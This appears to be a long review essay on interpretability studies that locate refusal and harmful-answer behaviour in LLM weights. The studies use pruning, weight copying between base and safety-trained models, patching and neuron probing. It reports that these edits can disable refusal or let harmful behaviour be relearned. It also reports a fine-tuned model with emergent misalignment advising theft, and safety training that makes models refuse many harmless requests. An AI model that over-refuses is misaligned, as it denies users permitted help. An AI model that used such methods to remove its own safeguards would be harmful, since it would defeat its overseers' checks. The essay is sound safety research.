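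| Measure | Llama-8B, before | Llama-8B, after | Qwen-14B, before | Qwen-14B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers (0–1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Harmful requests judged harmful | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Harmless requests judged harmless | 98% | 68% | 100% | 88% |
| Quality of explanations (1–5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |

Orgad and colleagues describe recognition and explanation as largely preserved. That is fair compared with the collapse in harmful answers, but the pruned Llama wrongly judged about a third of harmless requests to be harmful. This and the refusals of financial questions suggest that pruning also made the model more likely to treat requests as harmful.

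Pruning the weights for harmful answers left refusal intact or strengthened it, and pruning the weights for refusal left the ability to write harmful answers intact. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation and treat it as good evidence for separate mechanisms, because a difference in difficulty between the two tasks does not easily explain it.

The remaining combinations separated less cleanly. Pruning refusal weights also damaged explanations of why requests were harmful. After the more aggressive version, Qwen-14B's explanations were fluent but made no sense. For example, it objected to a request about software piracy because the phrase "pirate software" was ambiguous. Which abilities can be separated depends on the model. Pruning could remove recognition by itself from Qwen-14B, but in Llama, recognition declined along with trivia accuracy and general coherence.

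Orgad and colleagues describe the weight sets for the different abilities as largely disjoint, with an IoU below 0.033. But for sets this small, even an IoU near 0.03 would be far above chance. Pruning one set also sometimes damaged the ability linked to another, so a low overlap does not show that two abilities are independent.

### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

Orgad and colleagues argue that safety training created this separation. If so, pruning should work less well on models without such training, because removing harmful answers would also remove general ability. In the bypass test, pruning that lowered trivia accuracy by at most 0.05 cut harmfulness by 92.2% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but by only 47.5% in its base model.

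The Qwen models complicate the argument because their base versions were almost as separable as their chat versions. The 14B model scored 93.5% as a base model and 96.3% as a chat model, and the 32B scored 93.4% and 94.0%. Orgad and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pretraining data already contained examples of safe behavior, since the base models gave refusals or warnings in 40% to 48% of cases before any pruning. This is plausible, since Yu and colleagues also saw refusals in a smaller Qwen base model, but it means that base models can't always be treated as models without safety training in these comparisons.

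OLMo-3-7B can be examined more closely because its developers released checkpoints from each stage of training. The table gives the largest reduction in harmfulness that pruning achieved while trivia accuracy fell by no more than 0.10. The researchers ran the harder test, with refusal disabled, only on the last three checkpoints because the earlier ones are not chat models.

| OLMo-3-7B checkpoint | Reduction, bypass test | Change in refusals after pruning | Reduction, refusal disabled |
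|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 47.1% | −25 points | – |
| Mid-training | 54.7% | −32 points | – |
| Long-context training | 77.6% | 0 | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.4% | +50 points | 38.5% |
| Direct preference optimization | 98.0% | +20 points | 94.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | +11 points | 95.6% |

After supervised fine-tuning, pruning reduces harmful answers mainly by making the model refuse more, so most of the benefit disappears when refusal is disabled. After preference optimization, most of the benefit remains even with refusal disabled. Orgad and colleagues infer that training first adds a refusal gate, and that further training then reorganizes the weights so that harmful answers depend on a small, separate set. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had instruction tuning but no explicit safety training, resembles the earlier stage. Pruning cut its harmfulness by 90.4% in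 the bypass test and by 39.7% with refusal disabled.

The gap between the two stages depends on how much loss of trivia accuracy is allowed. These checkpoints start with an accuracy of about 0.44, so a loss of 0.10 is nearly a quarter of it. With a limit of 0.05, the reductions with refusal disabled were 38.5%, 83.1% and 72.8%. With a limit of 10% of each checkpoint's accuracy, or about 0.044, they were 29.2%, 36.6% and 29.3%, and the advantage of preference optimization nearly vanished. Whether a mechanism counts as separable should not depend on a difference of less than one percentage point in the permitted loss. Orgad and colleagues say that attributing the change to preference optimization would take a more controlled experiment, and the checkpoints all come from a single model's training.

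How well harmful answers can be separated from general ability also depends on model size. Among Qwen2.5 chat models, the two were inseparable at 1.5 billion parameters, separable with a significant loss of general ability at 7 billion, and most separable at 14 and 32 billion. A 7-billion-parameter model like OLMo may therefore be near the smallest size at which the method can separate them.

### Relearning what pruning removed

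Pruning did not erase the knowledge in harmful answers. When Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned the pruned models on a small number of harmful examples, much of the behavior returned. In the talk, Orgad said it came back almost entirely when the bypass was added, but the written study describes the recovery as partial. StrongREJECT gave many of the new answers high scores, but a second judge, which rated their usefulness to a malicious user, found more of them empty. Some had the numbered steps and vocabulary of a harmful answer without its content. Answers from the unpruned models treated the same way had a median usefulness score of 9 out of 10.

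The pruned weights were therefore necessary only for the model as it stood, since a little fine-tuning either rebuilt them or removed the need for them. The experiment doesn't show which happened, because fine-tuning was free to change the weights that pruning had set to zero. Freezing them at zero would distinguish the two, but Orgad had not tried it and expected fine-tuning to restore the behavior another way. So pruning of this kind is a small obstacle for anyone who can retrain the model.

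### The weights behind emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can make a model misbehave much more broadly, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In one of the study's examples, a model trained on bad medical advice told a user who was fed up with her husband to consider stealing from him. One possible explanation is that many kinds of bad answers rely on the same weights, so training that strengthens those weights for one subject also strengthens them for the rest.

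Orgad and colleagues tested the idea with three kinds of training data: bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. For each, they used 1,000 examples to choose weights, pruned those weights from the original model, then fine-tuned it on 5,000 other examples. They asked the fine-tuned model eight open-ended questions. An answer counted as emergent misalignment if GPT-4o judged it misaligned and coherent and if it fell outside the subject of the training data. For example, bad financial advice from a model trained on bad financial advice did not count.

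Pruning substantially reduced emergent misalignment, while random pruning had no such effect. In most cases, pruning worked about as well when the weights were chosen using data on a different subject from the fine-tuning data. The pruned models still learned to give the narrow bad advice as well as the unpruned ones did, even on the examples used to choose the weights, but the bad advice spread less to other subjects. This comparison is the most convincing part of the experiment because it separates learning a behavior from generalizing it.

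The weights behind emergent misalignment are not the same as those behind harmful answers, though. When Orgad and colleagues pruned the harmful-answer weights instead, emergent misalignment fell only occasionally, and by much less. There are therefore at least two mechanisms, one for complying with harmful requests and one for volunteering bad advice, rather than the single "unified mechanism" in the paper's title.

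*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) also found common structure across such models. It ranked attention heads in several fine-tuned models, and three of the top five locations recurred in all of them. But shared structure does not guarantee that bad behavior will spread. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with small LoRA matrices produced broad misalignment, while fine-tuning all the weights on the same data did not. Both runs started from the same weights, so the form of the weight update must matter too.

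## Copying weights from a trained model into its base model

Noise and pruning both damage a trained model to see what breaks. A researcher can also work in the opposite direction: start with the base model, which complies with many harmful requests, overwrite some of its weights with the trained model's values, and check whether the hybrid refuses. If θ₀ stands for the base weights and Δ for the change that training made, the hybrid has the weights

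θ₀ + Δ_S

where Δ_S equals Δ for the copied weights S and zero for all others.

Copying weights from a trained model into its base model applies the change that training made to those weights, whereas noise and deletion set weights to values that training never gave them. Copying also tests whether the weights are sufficient to produce the behavior in a network that otherwise lacks it, while deletion tests only whether the trained model's behavior depends on them.

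### Refusal in two pairs of models

In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari built hybrids from two pairs of base and trained models. The first pair is the 28-layer reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and its safety-trained version, RealSafe-R1-7B. The second is the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B and the trained model saferlhf_ultra_sft.

For each pair of base and trained models, the researchers took harmful prompts from three collections (TwinPrompt, SGXSTest and AdvBench) and kept 30 from each that the trained model refused and the base model answered. The base model should refuse about 0 of each 30 and the trained model about 30. The number a hybrid refuses shows how much of this difference the copied weights account for. The researchers read every answer and counted it as a refusal only if it explicitly rejected the request on grounds of harm or ethics.

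| Weights copied | RealSafe pair: TwinPrompt, SGXSTest, AdvBench | Llama pair: TwinPrompt, SGXSTest, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| All attention weights | 5, 2, 10 | 5, 0, 0 |
| All MLP weights | 19, 17, 27 | 21, 4, 17 |
| First five layers | 1, 3, 2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Middle five layers | 8, 2, 11 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Last five layers | 4, 2, 7 | 0, 0, 0 |
| First half of the layers | 8, 11, 10 | 18, 2, 10 |
| Second half of the layers | 9, 11, 18 | 0, 2, 0 |

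In every comparison, copying the MLP weights restored at least 2.7 times as many refusals as copying the attention weights. A larger check, on the RealSafe pair only, used 100 new harmful prompts selected in the same way. The MLP hybrid refused 61 of them and the attention hybrid refused 8.

However, the MLP layers hold more weights than the attention layers, about four times as many in Llama-3.1-8B by the layer sizes that Sun and colleagues list. In the Llama pair, copying the MLP weights restored 42 refusals in total and copying the attention weights restored 5, a larger gap than the sizes alone would suggest. In the RealSafe pair the totals were 63 and 17, a ratio of 3.7, but Qwen models of this size have nearly seven MLP weights for every attention weight. MLP weights therefore account for most of the transferable refusal in both pairs, but in the RealSafe pair an average attention weight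 may contribute as much as an average MLP weight, or more. Copying equal numbers of weights, chosen at random from each type, would have tested this.

The more effective half of the network also differed between the two pairs. In the Llama pair, copying the first half restored 30 refusals across the three collections, while copying the second half restored only 2. In the RealSafe pair, copying the second half restored more refusals, 44 of 100 in the larger check compared with 24 for the first half.

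### How firm is the lead of layers 8–11?

To look more closely at depth, Zong and colleagues divided the MLP weights into blocks of four layers, which gave seven blocks in the RealSafe pair and eight in the Llama pair. They then ran a greedy search for each pair and collection. They started with the block that restored the most refusals on its own, then repeatedly added whichever remaining block resulted in the most refusals, until they had added them all. The block covering layers 8 to 11, counting from 0, came first in all six searches.

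The margins were tiny. On SGXSTest, the block tied with four others in the RealSafe pair (3 refusals each) and with every other block in the Llama pair (zero refusals). The researchers broke these ties by counting answers that were safe without being explicit refusals. In the other four searches, the block won by one prompt (7 to 6, 10 to 9, 2 to 1 and 1 to 0).

A difference of one prompt is well within the noise, because the models' outputs were partly random. The researchers happened to measure this noise when they tested hybrids on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that can trigger mistaken refusals. They added the blocks in each of the three greedy orders, and each series ended with the same RealSafe hybrid, because the order makes no difference once all seven blocks are in place. That hybrid refused 3, 3 and 6 of the 30 prompts in the three tests.

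The six wins are not independent evidence, because the three searches within each pair compare the same copied weights. If each search had picked its first block at random, the chance that all six would agree is about 1 in 25,000. If each of the two pairs counts only once, the chance that they would agree is one in eight.

In the pooled counts for the RealSafe pair, copying layers 8–11 restored 20 of 90 refusals, and the next best block, layers 16–19, restored 15. In the larger check, layers 8–11 again restored the most, 13 of 100, but layers 20–23 restored 11. Layers 8–11 are a reasonable first guess for the RealSafe pair. In the Llama pair, they restored 3 of 90 refusals, and the evidence for any particular block is very weak.

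### Blocks that work only together

The blocks do not contribute independently to restoring refusals. Copying all of them together restores more refusals than the sum of the single-block results in one pair, and fewer in the other.

| Refusals restored | TwinPrompt | SGXSTest | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealSafe pair, sum over single blocks | 25 | 17 | 47 |
| RealSafe pair, all blocks together | 19 | 17 | 27 |
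| Llama pair, sum over single blocks | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama pair, all blocks together | 21 | 4 | 17 |

In the RealSafe pair, the single-block hybrids' refusals on AdvBench add up to more than the number of prompts, so some requests must have drawn refusals from more than one hybrid. In the Llama pair, copying any single block restored almost no refusals, but copying all eight restored 42. Random variation in the answers cannot explain a gap that large.

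A simple threshold would produce the Llama pattern. Suppose a model refuses when an internal signal passes 1, and training changed two blocks so that each adds 0.6. Copying either block alone into the base model would produce no refusals, so a map made by testing blocks one at a time this way would give both a score of zero. Resetting either block of the trained model to its base weights would stop every refusal, so a map made that way would show each block as necessary.

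The trouble is that a block has no fixed contribution to measure. If v(S) is the number of refusals when a set of blocks S comes from the trained model, the contribution of block b is

v(S with b added) − v(S)

and this can change with S. Layers 20–23 of the Llama pair are a striking case. Copied alone, they restored no refusals on any collection. Added last on TwinPrompt, they raised the count from 12 to 21, but when they joined six other blocks on SGXSTest, it fell from 8 to 4. A one-at-a-time map records only the case in which S is empty.

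Zong and colleagues emphasize that adding another trained block sometimes lowered the count, which happened in five of the six searches. In the RealSafe pair on TwinPrompt, six blocks restored 24 refusals and all seven restored only 19. Trained blocks may well interfere with one another, but the search would produce some declines even if they didn't. At each step it keeps the best of several noisy results, which favors lucky ones. The last step has only one block left to add, so its result doesn't get that advantage. The larger check also ended in a decline, but only from 64 to 61. The large gap between single blocks and full sets in the Llama pair is much better evidence of interaction.

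Testing every combination of the seven blocks would have been feasible, since there are only 128 and running 30 prompts on each would take 3,840 answers. The greedy search tries only 28 of them. With results for all 128, one could calculate each block's Shapley value, which is its contribution averaged over every order in which the blocks might be added. Treating the 28 layers separately would give about 268 million combinations, so a layer-by-layer analysis would have to rely on a sample.

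### Over-refusal comes along

Copying weights also made the base model refuse some harmless requests. In the RealSafe pair, the MLP hybrid refused 11 of 30 harmless TwinPrompt requests, while the attention hybrid refused none. In the larger check, the MLP hybrid refused 33 of 100 and the attention hybrid refused 2.

The 33% is the share of RealSafe's own mistaken refusals that carried over with the MLP weights. It is not an ordinary over-refusal rate, because the researchers had kept only harmless prompts that the trained model refused and the base model answered. RealSafe refuses a great many harmless prompts. *RealSafe-R1* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes training it on 15,000 examples, each a harmful prompt paired with a refusal. On XSTest, which contains both harmful prompts and harmless ones that resemble them, the share of prompts that the 7B model fully refused rose from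 35.5% to 98.0% for harmful prompts and from 8.4% to 88.8% for harmless ones.

Training had evidently taught this model to refuse almost anything that sounded dangerous, and the hybrid acquired part of that tendency. Correct refusals transferred more often (61%) than mistaken ones (33%). Copying layers 8–11 alone restored 13 correct refusals and only 1 mistaken one.

The MLP hybrid in the Llama pair refused none of the five harmless TwinPrompt requests that passed the filter. Zong and colleagues take this as a sign that its training may have been more selective, but with a true refusal rate of 37%, as in the RealSafe pair, five prompts would still produce no refusals about one time in ten. On SGXSTest, the same hybrid refused 3 of 18.

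### When a hybrid breaks down

A hybrid can fail to show a behavior even though the copied weights are important for it. Shao and Wu (2025), in *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?*, found this for mathematical reasoning. They copied one type of weight at a time from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model trained to reason at length, into its base model, and tested the hybrids on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

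The base model's accuracy was 6.7% and the trained model's was 23.3%. Copying the attention output matrices, which write each head's result into the residual stream, raised the base model's accuracy to 20.0%. Copying the MLP weights lowered it to zero, but this hybrid produced strings of repeated words, so its score can't be used to judge whether it had gained any ability to reason. The results therefore don't establish that reasoning is located in the attention output and not in the MLP layers.

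In models with 7 billion parameters, the gain from copying the attention output matrices also disappeared. Shao and Wu attribute this to a mismatch in the normalization weights, which rescale the residual stream before it enters each layer. Copying those weights too did not help, probably because they did not match the remaining base weights.

They then trained weights in place in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, updating only the attention output matrices, the normalization weights, and the input and output vocabulary layers. Accuracy on AIME rose from 16.7% to 36.7%, the same as with full training, but full training did better on a set of difficult science questions (59.1% against 52.0%). Training in place avoids the mismatch, but it shows only that those weights can learn to support reasoning, not that ordinary training puts the ability there.

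A successful hybrid is therefore stronger evidence than a failed one. For refusal, a hybrid that writes nonsense restores no refusals, so its block looks unimportant even if it matters. Zong and colleagues report no scores for their hybrids' general ability, which would have helped identify such cases.

### Measuring the effect of one head or neuron

Copying a single neuron's weights will almost never change a whole answer, so counting refusals is too coarse a way to measure the effect. Sun and colleagues needed a more sensitive measure for their method, weight patching, which copies one attention head or neuron at a time. They studied six formatting instructions that a program can check, such as writing the answer in capital letters or avoiding commas. Their main experiments used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-2-13B.

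The measure is a direction in the residual stream. The researchers gave the trained model hundreds of prompts with and without the instruction and averaged the difference in its stream at one token position:

v = average of (stream with the instruction − stream without it)

They computed v at each layer, added it to the base model's stream there, and chose the layer where this best restored the behavior. It was usually in the middle or later part of the network, with default settings of layer 17 of 28 in the smallest model and layer 20 of 32 in the 8B model. Let F be the similarity between a model's stream at that point and v. The restoration score of a head or neuron c is then

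score of c = average of [F(base with c copied) − F(base)] / [F(trained) − F(base)]

If F is 0.2 in the base model, 0.7 in the trained model and 0.3 in the hybrid, the score is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, so copying this one component closes a fifth of the gap. A negative score means that the copied weights move the stream away from v.

For a neuron, the researchers copied its incoming, gating and outgoing weights together. For an attention head, they copied the weights that form its queries (what the head looks for) and those that write its output. They left out the key and value weights because several heads share them in newer Llama models. Those weights determine how earlier tokens match a query and what information they pass on.

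The measure avoids the all-or-nothing scoring of refusal counts, but it depends on finding a reliable direction. The researchers could find one only for these six instructions, since the directions for the others in the same benchmark were too weak to use.

### Estimating every swap from one gradient

Exact weight patching requires a separate hybrid for every component, and Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 neurons. Sun and colleagues therefore use an estimate called first-order weight attribution:

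estimated score of c = average of [sum of (w − w₀) · ∂F/∂w] / [F(trained) − F(base)]

The sum is over the weights in c, and the gradient is computed on the base model. Weight attribution multiplies this gradient by the change that training made to each weight, whereas the SNIP score multiplies a gradient by the whole weight. The method is attribution patching applied to weights instead of activations, and one gradient computation per prompt is enough to score every head and neuron.

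The table shows how many of the top 20 heads and top 1,000 neurons the exact and estimated rankings had in common, and how long the neuron rankings took.

| Model | Shared heads | Shared neurons | Time for neurons, exact | Time for neurons, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66% | 80% | 25 hours | 6 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5% | 53% | 5.6 days | 5 seconds |
| Llama-2-13B | 66% | 49% | 20 days | 28 seconds |

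Two random sets of 1,000 neurons would share less than half a percent of their neurons, so the estimate is informative at every size. But in the 13B model it misses about half of the neurons that exact patching ranks highest. Some of these may lie just below the cutoff, while others may have effects that are far from linear, like weight B in the two-weight example. The researchers' neuron maps come from the estimate, and they ran exact neuron swaps on only a limited set of cases, according to an appendix.

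Because the estimate is a sum over weights, the estimated effect of copying several components always equals the sum of their separate estimates, however accurate the gradients are. It would therefore miss interactions like those in the Llama refusal hybrids, where blocks had a large effect together but almost none individually. Instruction following seems to involve similar interactions. When Sun and colleagues disabled early neurons in Llama-3.2-3B, performance collapsed abruptly after a fairly small number, although no single neuron accounted for the behavior.

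### Sources and routers

To compare weights with activations, Sun and colleagues ran a form of activation patching on the same pairs of models. They gave both models the same prompt, copied one component's activation from the trained model into the base model's run, and computed the same restoration score. Other researchers have used cross-model patching to study safety training. In *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024), patching activations from about 20,000 neurons recovered over 90% of a tuned model's safety performance.

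Activation patching tended to identify heads in the middle layers, while weight patching tended to identify neurons in the early layers. For the capital-letters instruction, the two methods' top components overlapped little in any of the three Llama models.

Sun and colleagues explain the difference by the separate roles of neurons and attention heads. Training changes early neurons so that they write a signal about the instruction into the residual stream, and heads in the middle layers gather that signal and route it to where the model produces its answer. A routing head's activation in the trained model contains the signal, so copying it into the base model restores much of the behavior. Copying only the head's weights restores little, because the base model produces hardly any signal for the head to route.

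Tests on groups of components in Llama-3.2-3B fit this account. Disabling a few of the early heads that activation patching ranked highest badly damaged the trained model's performance, but copying their weights into the base model recovered little of the behavior. The trained model also needed the early neurons that weight patching ranked highest, and copying their weights restored much of the behavior. The same was true of some late neurons, which appear to turn the signal into the required format. Heads and neurons differed in the same way for the other instructions, and for the capital-letters instruction in Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models.

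Ranking neurons by the change in their incoming weights alone, or their gating weights alone, gave a result similar to the full ranking, but ranking them by the change in their outgoing weights alone did not. Training seems to have mainly changed what activates these neurons, and to a lesser extent what they output once active.

The researchers also traced the signal backward from the 20 heads with the highest activation scores. For each head, they computed which change in its input would most increase F, then looked for the neurons whose trained weights pushed the input in that direction. On average across the six instructions, weight patching had also found 34% to 37% of these neurons, depending on the model. For the best-matching head, the overlap was 54% to 57%. This is far above chance, but some agreement is expected because both rankings multiply the same weight changes by gradients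 derived from the same measure. Tracing back from randomly chosen heads would show how much of the agreement is specific to the routing heads.

The choice of weights to copy may also exaggerate the split. A head's attention depends on keys as well as queries, and weight patching leaves the keys unchanged. If training altered a head mainly through its key or value weights, the head would have a high activation score and a low weight score, just like a router whose own weights had not changed. The routing heads paid more attention to the instruction in the trained model than in the base model, but the experiment does not establish how much of that change came from their inputs and how much from the weights that the researchers did not copy.

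Because F reads the stream at one chosen layer, components after that layer cannot affect it, and any "source" it identifies must come earlier. Sun and colleagues scored later components separately, by how close they brought the base model's next-token probabilities to the trained model's. The advantage of early neurons over middle ones is real, but it applies only to the part of the network before the chosen layer.

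It is unclear whether refusal has the same early source. The evidence in both studies points more to MLP weights than to attention weights, but copying the MLP weights of layers 0–3 restored only 9 of 90 refusals in the RealSafe pair, fewer than half as many as copying those of layers 8–11. Early neurons might still matter in combination with later ones, but single-block hybrids would not show this. Running weight patching on RealSafe and its base model, with a direction that separates refusals from ordinary answers, would allow a more direct comparison.

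### What else did training change?

A swap also copies changes unrelated to the behavior under study, which is a serious problem in the Llama pair. The trained model in that pair started from the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B and then received safety training. If the base model was the pretrained version, as its name suggests, the copied weights also include the changes from general instruction tuning. Some blocks might then have restored refusals by making the hybrid behave more like an assistant in general, and others might have mattered only because a model must recognize a request before it can refuse it.

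The RealSafe pair is a cleaner comparison because the two models differ by a single round of training on refusals. Even so, Zhang and colleagues found that the 7B model's score on TruthfulQA rose from 38.5% to 45.8%, while its score on a coding benchmark fell from 34.3% to 30.7%. The training refusals also included written reasoning about risk, so the copied weights may carry a tendency to look for risks as well as to refuse.

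Sun and colleagues allow that their models may differ in more than following instructions. Measuring similarity to a direction for one instruction helps, because a change in general tone should have little effect on that similarity. A component that helps the model read any kind of instruction could still score well. But the six instructions shared few top components, and copying the early neurons found for one instruction usually helped most with that instruction, so much of what weight patching found must be more specific than a general ability to follow instructions.

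RealSafe's base model refused about a third of the harmful XSTest prompts before any safety training. But Zong and colleagues kept only requests that the base model answered, so their hybrids can locate only the refusals that training added.

A third model would help to separate refusal from the other effects of training. Researchers could train one copy of the base model on refusals and another on an equal number of harmless requests, answered helpfully in the same format and reasoning style. They would then copy the same block from each into the base model separately. If only the block from the refusal-trained copy made the hybrid refuse, general changes in format and reasoning style could not explain the refusal.

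## Feed-forward neurons that shape refusals

In the weight-swapping experiments, MLP layers carried most of the transferable refusal, and each of those layers contains thousands of neurons. In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) looked for the individual neurons involved. Their method keeps the weights fixed and ranks neurons by how they respond to changes in the prompt. The researchers set weights to zero only afterward, to check whether the top-ranked neurons matter.

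### Scoring a neuron by its response to the prompt

A chat model usually commits to refusing or complying with its first word, so Liu and colleagues measure which way it leans just before it writes that word. For every token in its vocabulary, the model computes a logit, a score that it then converts into a probability. The refusal gap is

F = average logit of refusal tokens − average logit of compliance tokens

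where refusal tokens are openings such as "Sorry" and compliance tokens are openings such as "Sure". A positive gap predicts a refusal. In Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, the sign of the gap matched what the model went on to write for 94% to 100% of harmful prompts.

The researchers run each harmful prompt twice, once as written and once in a slightly altered form that a person would read the same way but that the model recognizes less easily. The score of neuron n is

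I_n = c_n × (activation on altered prompt − activation on original prompt)

The coupling c_n is the amount by which the neuron's outgoing weights raise the refusal gap for each unit of activation. It depends only on the weights. A neuron ranks high if it reacts to the change in the prompt and also influences the first word. An invented example with four neurons shows how the score works:

| Neuron | Coupling | Activation, original | Activation, altered | Score | Change in gap if zeroed |
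|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 3 | 1 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| B | −0.3 | −2 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| C | 0.01 | 10 | 2 | −0.08 | −0.1 |
| D | 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 0 | −1.5 |

The ranking ignores the sign of the score, so A and B come first. B's coupling and activation are both negative, so B supports refusal. C reacts strongly to the prompt but hardly affects the first word. Zeroing D would do the most damage, but D scores zero because its activation is the same for both prompts. It might favor the word "I" whatever the request. The score picks out neurons that respond to the difference between the prompts, and these may not be the ones that contribute most to the gap.

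The formula closely resembles attribution patching, with the coupling in place of the gradient. This saves a backward pass, but the coupling covers only a neuron's direct path to the output, whereas the gradient covers every path. The formula can therefore miss an early neuron whose signal reaches the output through later layers. The top-ranked neurons in Qwen3-4B came from roughly the last fifth of the network, where the direct path matters most.

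### Fifty neurons in Qwen3-4B

Qwen3-4B has 350,208 MLP neurons. Liu and colleagues scored them with 16 harmful prompts, then set the outgoing weights of the top 50 (0.014% of the total) to zero. The refusal gap fell by 64%, while zeroing 50 random neurons in the same layers changed it by 0.2%. On 200 new prompts from HarmBench, the gap fell by 57%. To test whether these neurons were sufficient to cause refusal, the researchers copied the 50 neurons' activations from harmful prompts into runs on six harmless ones, and the model refused all six.

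The selection was also stable. Selecting neurons separately on two random halves of the prompts gave sets of 50 that shared 47 neurons (an IoU of 0.89), although this is only one comparison.

The model may still refuse when the gap is smaller. Zeroing the neurons changed the form of the answer for 80% of the 520 AdvBench requests. For 296 of these, the model replaced its standard refusal with a warning that the act was illegal or unethical. Only three answers counted as harmful compliance, and all three contained disclaimers. Liu and colleagues conclude that the 50 neurons control how the model refuses rather than whether it refuses.

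The 96 answers classified as unclear weaken this conclusion somewhat. Some began with the title of an article or the opening of a story before changing course. But even if all 96 counted as compliance, the compliance rate would be 19%, far below the share of answers that changed form.

A smaller test in the same paper seems to contradict the AdvBench result. Of 14 prompts that the intact model refused, 12 (86%) flipped to "compliance" when the researchers zeroed the same 50 neurons. The paper doesn't settle why, but the most likely explanation is that the smaller test counted any answer without a standard refusal as compliance. On AdvBench, 76% of answers changed from a refusal to a warning, an unclear answer or compliance, which is fairly close to the 86% in the smaller test.

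The same ambiguity also affects Liu and colleagues' report that warnings survived the zeroing of 500 neurons, and that a still deeper habit of arguing against harmful premises survived every test. But with 1,000 neurons zeroed, the responses to all 14 prompts counted as compliance.

The classification of answers also depends on small differences in wording. Zeroing the neurons appeared to improve the answers to seven prompts about suicide, which moved from "unclear" to "refusal". In the published example, "I am unable to provide information" became "I cannot provide information".

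Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, where Liu and colleagues work, described the finding more starkly to the public. It wrote that refusal "lives in a thin template layer" that an attacker could disable, and recommended the company's own products as extra protection. Its article includes the 80% figure but omits the three cases of compliance and the warnings that remained. In the paper, the full phrase is a thin template layer "over robust safety". The experiment supports the claim of a thin template layer better than the claim of robust safety, but it is not evidence that safety in Qwen3-4B consists only of the template.

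### Refusal, or the word "sorry"?

The choice of tokens in the refusal gap strongly affects which neurons the method finds. When Liu and colleagues reduced the compliance tokens from five to two, 78% to 86% of the top 50 neurons stayed the same. The overlap was 54% when they expanded the refusal tokens from one to three, and 30% when they used a different refusal token.

In Llama-3.1-8B, separate searches for the first four tokens of a refusal found sets that shared only 1 to 5 of their 50 neurons. The researchers consider this appropriate, since a new token defines a new target. But two different words can begin the same refusal. If most of the neurons change when the word does, many of them probably control wording, which fits the AdvBench result.

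Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, point out a related weakness in their own work: they selected weights using refusal tokens, then judged the results with a classifier that is sensitive to the same phrases. A model that had only learned to begin its answers like refusals could pass both tests. To guard against this, they also tested their models on 45 new categories of harmful request, and the effect carried over.

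The experiment made models refuse more by zeroing rows of weight matrices that favored compliance. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusals of hateful and criminal requests rose to between 82% and 95%, while zeroing the same number of random rows in each layer had no such effect. Between 69% and 78% of the top-ranked rows held incoming or gating weights of MLP neurons. Two ways of scoring the rows chose sets that barely overlapped (an IoU of 0.03 to 0.06), yet both increased refusals, so different edits can produce the same behavior. The edits also raised mistaken refusals on a hard test of harmless requests from 30% to between 57% and 88%.

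### Qwen, Llama and Gemma

Liu and colleagues compared their ranking with three gradient-based ones on six models. The table shows how much the refusal gap fell when they zeroed the top 10 or top 50 neurons. A negative number means the gap grew.

| Model | Top 10, perturbation probing | Top 10, best gradient method | Top 50, perturbation probing | Top 50, best gradient method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
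| Qwen3.5-2B | −4.5% | 2.1% | 29.2% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.2% | 40.7% | 61.2% | 51.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.4% | 31.5% | 56.9% | 63.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.7% | 48.5% | 58.0% | 64.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −3.6% | 18.7% | 33.7% | 49.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.7% | 25.2% | 30.2% | 43.4% |

In their main text, they compare the 56% against 41% on Qwen3-4B with the 30% against 43% on Llama-3.1-8B, and conclude that perturbation probing works better on Qwen models and gradients work better on Llama models. However, the Qwen figures are for 10 neurons and the Llama figures are for 50. With 50 neurons, perturbation probing beats the best of three methods only on Qwen3-4B, though that is a demanding standard. The result for 10 neurons is also fragile, since on the 200 HarmBench prompts the top 10 neurons lowered Qwen3-4B's gap by only 1.8%.

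A gradient of the refusal gap is already specific to that gap, so Liu and colleagues are unconvincing when they argue that gradients find neurons that matter for any task while their score finds neurons specific to refusal. A comparison with attribution patching, which was not among the three methods, would show whether perturbation probing's advantage on Qwen3-4B comes from the difference between prompts or from the direct coupling. Eswar and colleagues also found that no scoring method was best everywhere. One of their two methods won nine of ten comparisons on two small Llama models, but neither was better overall on Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen3-8B.

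Zeroing the selected neurons lowered the refusal gap by 39% in Gemma-3-4B but had no effect on it in Gemma-2-9B or Gemma-4. Liu and colleagues suggest that Gemma-2's extra normalization steps, which rescale each layer's output, prevent the intervention from affecting refusal. They also report that attention cancels the refusal signal from earlier MLP layers before the model chooses its first word.

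Normalization alone cannot explain the null result, because zeroing 200 neurons selected for sycophancy lowered the corresponding gap in Gemma-2-9B by 58%. The score may also have picked the wrong neurons and missed others that matter a great deal. The extra normalization makes the simple coupling inaccurate, and Liu and colleagues had to develop a correction for such models.

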